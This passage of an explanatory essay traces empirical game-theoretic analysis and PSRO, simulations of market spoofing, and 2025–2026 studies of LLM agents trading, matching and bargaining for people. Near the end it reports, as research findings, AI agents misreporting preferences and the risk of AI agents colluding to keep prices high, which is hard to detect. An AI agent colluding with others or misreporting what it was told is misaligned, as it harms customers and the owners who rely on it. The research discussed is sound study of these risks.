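Unlike the agent-based economics that Tesfatsion described, EGTA tests whether an agent would want to keep its rules. Wellman was not the first to combine simulation and game theory this way. The survey traces the idea of a game restricted to a few strategies to Olivier Armantier and colleagues in 2000, and the first game estimated from simulations to William Walsh's 2001 dissertation. Walsh and a group at IBM then argued for the approach in 2002. Wellman's group at Michigan named it and developed it over the next two decades.

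### Using machine learning to find strategies

In early EGTA studies, people wrote the candidate strategies by hand. Steve Phelps and colleagues automated the search in 2006 with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new strategies from the most successful existing ones. In 2009 Julian Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more.

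Researchers studied the continuous double auction. After finding an equilibrium among existing bidding strategies, they trained a new strategy to earn as much as possible against it, added the new strategy to the game and repeated the process. The new strategies outperformed the hand-written ones. The equilibrium was also more stable than any previously identified, according to the University of Michigan's *Game theory and machine learning offer better bidding strategies*. Wellman suggested that traders could use the method to choose a bidding strategy in real markets, though not to predict price movements. The evidence came from simulated auctions, so the method's usefulness to traders would also depend on how closely a simulator matched the real market and its traders.

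Brendan McMahan and colleagues had already introduced the idea of training a new strategy against the current equilibrium in 2003, calling it the "double oracle" method. An oracle is any procedure that finds the best reply to a given opponent. Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning as the oracle in a simulated market. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind combined EGTA with deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks, and called the method policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

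PSRO follows the same loop but lets the designer choose the opponents for training. A strategy trained only against the current equilibrium can become too specialised and do badly against other opponents. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed, among other options, a mixture in which every earlier strategy appears with at least some minimum probability. Michigan researchers had already found that looking beyond the equilibrium could speed up the search in a simple auction game, even if that only meant adding random strategies.

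PSRO brought many more researchers to EGTA, and they are still working on PSRO's weaknesses. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies simulating the game as the part of PSRO that takes the most computation, the same obstacle that Wellman's group faced with the supply chain game. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites the rules for choosing training opponents to make PSRO converge faster.

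### Spoofing in financial markets

Wellman's group has used EGTA extensively to study financial trading, including spoofing, a form of manipulation in which a trader places orders to mislead others. Suppose a trader buys shares at $100 and then places large orders to buy more at $99, planning to cancel them. Other traders see the orders, conclude that demand is strong and bid $101. The spoofer sells to them and cancels its orders.

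In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman simulated a market with two kinds of ordinary trader. One kind ignored the list of outstanding orders, and the other used it to predict prices. Spoofing can directly mislead only the second kind, so the damage depends on how many traders choose to learn from the list. That choice depends on how much spoofing there is. EGTA is useful here because a simulation with a fixed mix of traders would miss this effect. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), including Wellman, extended the model to measure the harm from spoofing and to compare market rules and trading strategies that might reduce it.

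Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), again with Wellman, found that spoofing was much less profitable and hurt other traders much less in simulated markets with high liquidity, where traders can easily buy and sell without moving the price. Regulators might use such results to decide which markets to watch most closely, but the size of the effect in a real market would depend on how its traders form their predictions.

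### Choosing between equilibria

A game can have several equilibria, and a search may settle on a poor one. Suppose two firms earn 5 each if both use trading system A, 3 each if both use system B, and nothing if they use different systems. The firms are in equilibrium whenever they use the same system. But if an EGTA study starts with only B and searches for profitable deviations, it will never add A, because a firm that switches alone drops from 3 to nothing.

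Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025), in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, changed PSRO to make this less likely. In each round, their method builds a policy that imitates behaviour with high total payoffs. It then trains a new strategy to do well against the current solution while staying close to that policy. In a bargaining game and a social dilemma, the method tended to find equilibria with higher total payoffs than standard PSRO, without extra simulation.

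Another 2025 paper, *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman), used a stricter definition of equilibrium to guide the search. A Nash equilibrium in a bargaining game can depend on an empty threat. For example, a seller with costs of $3 might threaten to refuse any offer below $9, and the buyer might give in, even though the seller would be better off accepting $8. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* rules this out by requiring each agent to make its best choice at every point in the game. The researchers kept the order of moves in their model so that they could compute such equilibria. Training new strategies against subgame perfect equilibria led to an equilibrium faster than training against ordinary Nash equilibria.

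Choosing better among equilibria cannot help when the best outcome is not an equilibrium, as with the two T programs in the invented trading game. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a designer who asks only for an equilibrium in such a game accepts a lower total payoff, perhaps without noticing. Cooperation can become an equilibrium if the agents meet repeatedly and base their choices on what happened before. Even then, agents may not find it. Liu, Riemer and colleagues report in *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games* that groups of LLM agents in repeated games often settle on equilibria with low total payoffs.

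## How does the field now study AI agents that trade for people?

Researchers now let LLM agents, programs whose decisions come from a large language model, buy and sell for real people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, employees told their Claude agents what they wanted to trade and how to negotiate. One asked for the style of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agents then posted offers on Slack, the company's messaging platform, with no human intervention. About seventy people took part in December 2025, and within a week their agents had closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*

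### Markets as the default interface

Wellman had argued thirty years earlier that software agents would need to do business in this way. In *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a short position paper from 1995, he described three premises of economics and claimed that AI researchers were increasingly adopting them.

One premise is that the basic problem is allocating resources. Every decision commits time, money or attention that could have gone to something else. Wellman admitted this was a tautology, but he thought it exposed a weakness in much AI research. In 1982 the AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed that an agent will select an action if it knows the action leads to one of its goals. This rule doesn't help a program that can get a job done today for $50 or tomorrow for $10, because both actions reach the goal. To choose between them, the program needs a measure of how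 much a day's delay matters.

Economists also assume that an agent is rational, meaning it does what best serves its preferences, given what it knows and can do. The preferences can be anything, as long as they are consistent with each other and with the agent's behaviour. A program can therefore be rational and still pursue something its owner does not want.

The last premise is that decisions are decentralised. People have to decide separately because they have separate brains, connected by slow and unreliable channels. Wellman conceded that the case was less clear for computers, which communicate more directly. But companies and researchers were already promoting "software agents" that acted on their own and dealt with other agents. Anyone who designed rules for these agents faced the same problem as an economist working on mechanism design.

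Sometimes, though, the designer of an agent cannot choose the rules. Wellman argued that in human society "the market system is the de facto default interface". Two programs from different companies may have no other protocol in common, but both can deal in goods and prices because the people around them already do. He concluded that designers should equip their agents to use markets. This argument does not depend on markets being the best way to coordinate programs.

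### Rules for rational machines

Wellman returned to the subject in 2015 with David Parkes, the Harvard computer scientist who had helped announce the EC conference's new name. In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*, they described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic version of the perfectly rational agent in economic theory. If researchers came close, someone would have to design the rules for an economy of such agents, and those rules might be quite different from the ones people use.

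One of their illustrations was a Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator. The two computer owners choosing between a high and a low price faced this kind of dilemma. Each earned more by charging the low price, whatever the other charged, but both earned more if both charged the high price than if both charged the low one.

Now suppose these two sellers can delegate the decision to a mediator, which follows a published rule. If both delegate, it charges the high price for both. If only one delegates, it charges the low price for that seller. The table shows what a seller earns from each choice:

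| Seller's choice | Other charges high | Other charges low | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| High price | $5 | $1 | $1 |
| Low price | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| Delegate | $6 | $3 | $5 |

Delegating never earns less than charging the low price, and it earns $2 more if the other seller also delegates. When both delegate, a seller who stops delegating earns at most $3 instead of $5. Both charging the low price is still an equilibrium, but neither seller would lose anything by delegating instead. The sellers have to trust the mediator's rule but not each other. Customers would be worse off because the mediator keeps prices high.

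Parkes and Wellman also discussed *strategy-proof* mechanisms, in which truthful reporting is an agent's best strategy whatever the others do. One example is an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Following the economist Hal Varian, they expected that AIs might fit this kind of theory better than people do.

No program can be perfectly rational, because working out the best action takes time and computing power. Parkes and Wellman accepted this. They cared more about whether AIs would come close enough to rationality for the theory to be useful. That is an empirical question, and by 2026 researchers could test it on LLM agents.

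### Do LLM agents report truthfully?

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested strategy-proof mechanisms in markets without prices, such as the assignment of pupils to schools. The best-known mechanism for this is deferred acceptance. Each pupil applies to her favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A school can drop a pupil it has kept if an applicant it ranks higher applies later. The process ends when no rejected pupil has anywhere left to apply.

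Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for pupils. Because all places are provisional until the end, a pupil loses nothing by trying a popular school before a safer one. The older Boston mechanism is not strategy-proof, because schools fill their places permanently in each round. A pupil who misses her first choice may then find her second choice full, so she might do better to list the safer school first.

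In each run of the experiment, five LLM agents competed for five places. Each had a true ranking of the places but could submit any ranking. Each agent also knew the others' true preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a profitable lie. Hoshino and colleagues compared five mechanisms with two forms of free negotiation, in which the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. They tested two models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries) with five sets of preferences, and ran every combination 100 times.

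The mechanisms generally did better than negotiation. A matching is *stable* if no applicant and school would both prefer each other to what they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of runs in every combination. Agents negotiating in random pairs did so in at most 60% of runs in any combination. When applicants could choose whom to talk to, the agents reached a stable matching in 99% or 100% of runs in three combinations, but the rate was usually below 70%.

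The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people do. In a human experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, whose instructions Hoshino's team reused, only 45 to 55% of participants were truthful under deferred acceptance. Parkes and Wellman expected this difference, but the agents may not have been truthful for the reason the theory gives. Cerrone and colleagues had also tested a variant of deferred acceptance that gives applicants better places overall but sometimes rewards lying, and 65 to 70% of people were truthful under it. Hoshino's team predicted that LLM agents would lie more than people under this variant, since a rational agent lies when it benefits from doing so. The agents were again more truthful than people, so they may simply tend to pass on the ranking they receive.

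The agents did not always report their preferences truthfully. Top trading cycles, another of the mechanisms, lets applicants trade the priority they have at different schools. It is strategy-proof, meaning that no applicant can gain by misreporting its preferences. If all applicants are truthful, the result is always efficient, meaning that no applicant could do better without another doing worse. But in some of the job-market tests, fewer than half the runs were efficient. In every inefficient run, at least one agent must have misreported its preferences, which is a failure of reasoning because honesty was already the best strategy. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning step switched off, so more careful reasoning might have prevented some of these mistakes.

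### LLM traders in a double auction

In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people trading in a double auction could find the competitive equilibrium even though each knew only their own value or cost. Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated one of his experiments with LLM agents in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026).

Their market had 11 buyers, with values from $0.75 to $3.25, and 11 sellers with the same range of costs. At the equilibrium price of $2, six pairs trade and share gains of $7.50. There were five rounds, and in each round an agent could trade once. The software picked agents at random, up to 300 times a round, and each could improve on the best outstanding offer from its own side or accept the best one from the other side. All the agents in a market used the same model, and the researchers ran each market ten times. The final rounds compare with Smith's as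 follows:

| Traders | Trades | Typical distance of prices from $2 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 23 cents | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 56 cents | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 31 cents | 67% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | 7 cents | not given |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, showed the steady movement towards equilibrium that Smith had seen. GPT-5.4 did worst overall, and in one round its agents captured 36% of the possible gains ($2.70 of $7.50).

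The agents lost these gains by haggling. Most of them improved their offers one cent at a time, so closing a gap of $1 could take 100 of the round's 300 turns. Gemini's agents accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents, but GPT-5.4's usually waited until it had almost disappeared. Many rounds ended before agents who could have profited from a trade had made one.

More sophisticated traders do not necessarily make a better market. Gode and Sunder's "zero intelligence" traders did well because random offers soon overlap. The simple program that won the Santa Fe tournament relied on other traders to close the gap between the bid and the asking price. If every trader waits for others to do this, the gap closes slowly and trades are lost.

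It is unclear whether the agents or the rules were at fault. If a single GPT-5.4 agent could have earned more by accepting offers sooner, its reasoning was poor. If it would have earned less, holding out was sensible and the designer should change the rules, perhaps by requiring larger improvements or allowing more time. EGTA could settle this by simulating markets in which some agents accept sooner and comparing their profits, but Struski and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that longer rounds might produce more trades, but point out that a slow market is less efficient while it approaches equilibrium.

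### How much should agents know about each other?

A designer also has to decide what information to give the agents. Erdogan and colleagues varied that information in three kinds of market, using ten models and telling every agent to maximise its own gains.

Their double auction had three buyers and three sellers, who each submitted one final price. In one version, the agents learned how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, and in another they learned the exact values and costs. With the exact figures, Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1%, Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell only slightly, from 93.6% to 92.0%.

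To see why, suppose a buyer values an item at $90 and the seller's cost is $30. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might cautiously offer $75 and the seller might ask for $50, and they trade. If they know both figures, each can see that there is $60 to divide, so the buyer might offer only $45 while the seller asks for $75, and they don't trade. In the experiment, sellers using every model asked for more above their costs when they had the exact figures, and buyers using nine of the ten models offered less relative to their values.

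These agents may have been rational. In the example, any price between $30 and $90 is an equilibrium if both sides name it, but the agents have no way to agree on one. The designer caused the problem by giving the agents information that encouraged them to demand more, without giving them a way to reconcile their demands.

Exact values can also help. In a second experiment, two agents exchanged messages to trade goods that each valued differently. With exact values instead of rankings, Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, while GPT-6 Sol's fell from 97.7% to 90.8%. GPT-6 Sol's agents made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but reduced the total. In markets where one side had more chances to do this, that side gained 11.1 percentage points from the extra information and the other lost 22.5. But these markets had only two goods. With ten goods,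 a beneficial trade is much harder to find, and exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

Erdogan and colleagues gave the exact values to a mediator, which proposed the exchange with the highest total gain for both agents to approve or reject. The results were close to the best possible. Agents negotiating directly in the same markets, however, did better with less detail. This mediator did a different job from the one in Parkes and Wellman's example, but both change the result by changing the rules, without making the agents less selfish.

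The agents came closest to textbook rationality in the third experiment, in which a buyer and a seller bargained over one item. With only two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other must accept or reject it. In theory, a rational agent will accept any gain, however small, so the agent making the offer should demand nearly everything. People often reject such lopsided offers, but when both sides had the exact figures, GPT-5.1 sellers who reached a deal took 97.3% of the gains if they made the offer and 0.4% if they received it.

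In 8.9% of the negotiations in which Claude Sonnet 5 was given only its own value or cost, it tried to accept a deal that would have left it worse off than no deal. It never did so when it was also given the other side's figure. Those attempts were failures of basic reasoning, because the model always had its own figure and could have compared it with the price.

### What agents know about their owners

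In all these experiments, the researchers gave the agents exact preferences, but a person who uses an agent to trade doesn't usually have a list of what each good is worth to them.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. An agent then traded on each employee's behalf on an open trading floor to find them a book. The employees also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well each agent understood its owner's tastes.

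After a five-minute chat, the agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic called the agents' result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

Better market rules would not solve this problem. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that its owner prefers thrillers to history and swaps a history book for a thriller. The trade is a gain according to the agent's mistaken preferences, and a strategy-proof mechanism would only encourage it to report those preferences truthfully. The agent needs to ask its owner better questions, or the owner needs a chance to correct it before it trades.

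### Risks beyond a single market

Wellman's own concerns have also widened. In February 2025 he and many co-authors released a report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. *Multi-Agent Risks* divides failures among groups of AI agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but fail to act together. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate, though all could benefit. In collusion, they cooperate when they shouldn't, as when sellers use a mediator to keep prices high.

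Collusion may be especially hard to detect among LLM agents. Struski and colleagues point out that treating prices above the competitive level as a sign of collusion assumes that honest traders would reach the competitive price. In their market, GPT-5.4 mini's average price stayed above $2 in all five rounds, although the experiment didn't instruct the agents to collude. Regulators would need to establish how a model trades when it isn't colluding before they could treat high prices as evidence.

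*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, classifies whole economies of AI agents by whether someone designed them and by how easily effects can pass between them and the human economy. Wellman's WALRAS was designed and sealed off, since its programs traded imaginary goods inside one computer. Project Deal was also designed, but its agents spent real money. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast agent economy to emerge without a plan and with few barriers to the human one. The default interface argument implies the same outcome if agents join the markets that people already use.

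They warn that such an economy could create systemic financial risk and increase inequality, and they propose auctions that would share resources fairly among agents. Project Swap suggests one way inequality could grow. When Anthropic reran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. People who can afford better models may therefore get better deals, and those who can't may be unable to make up the difference by telling their agents to bargain harder.
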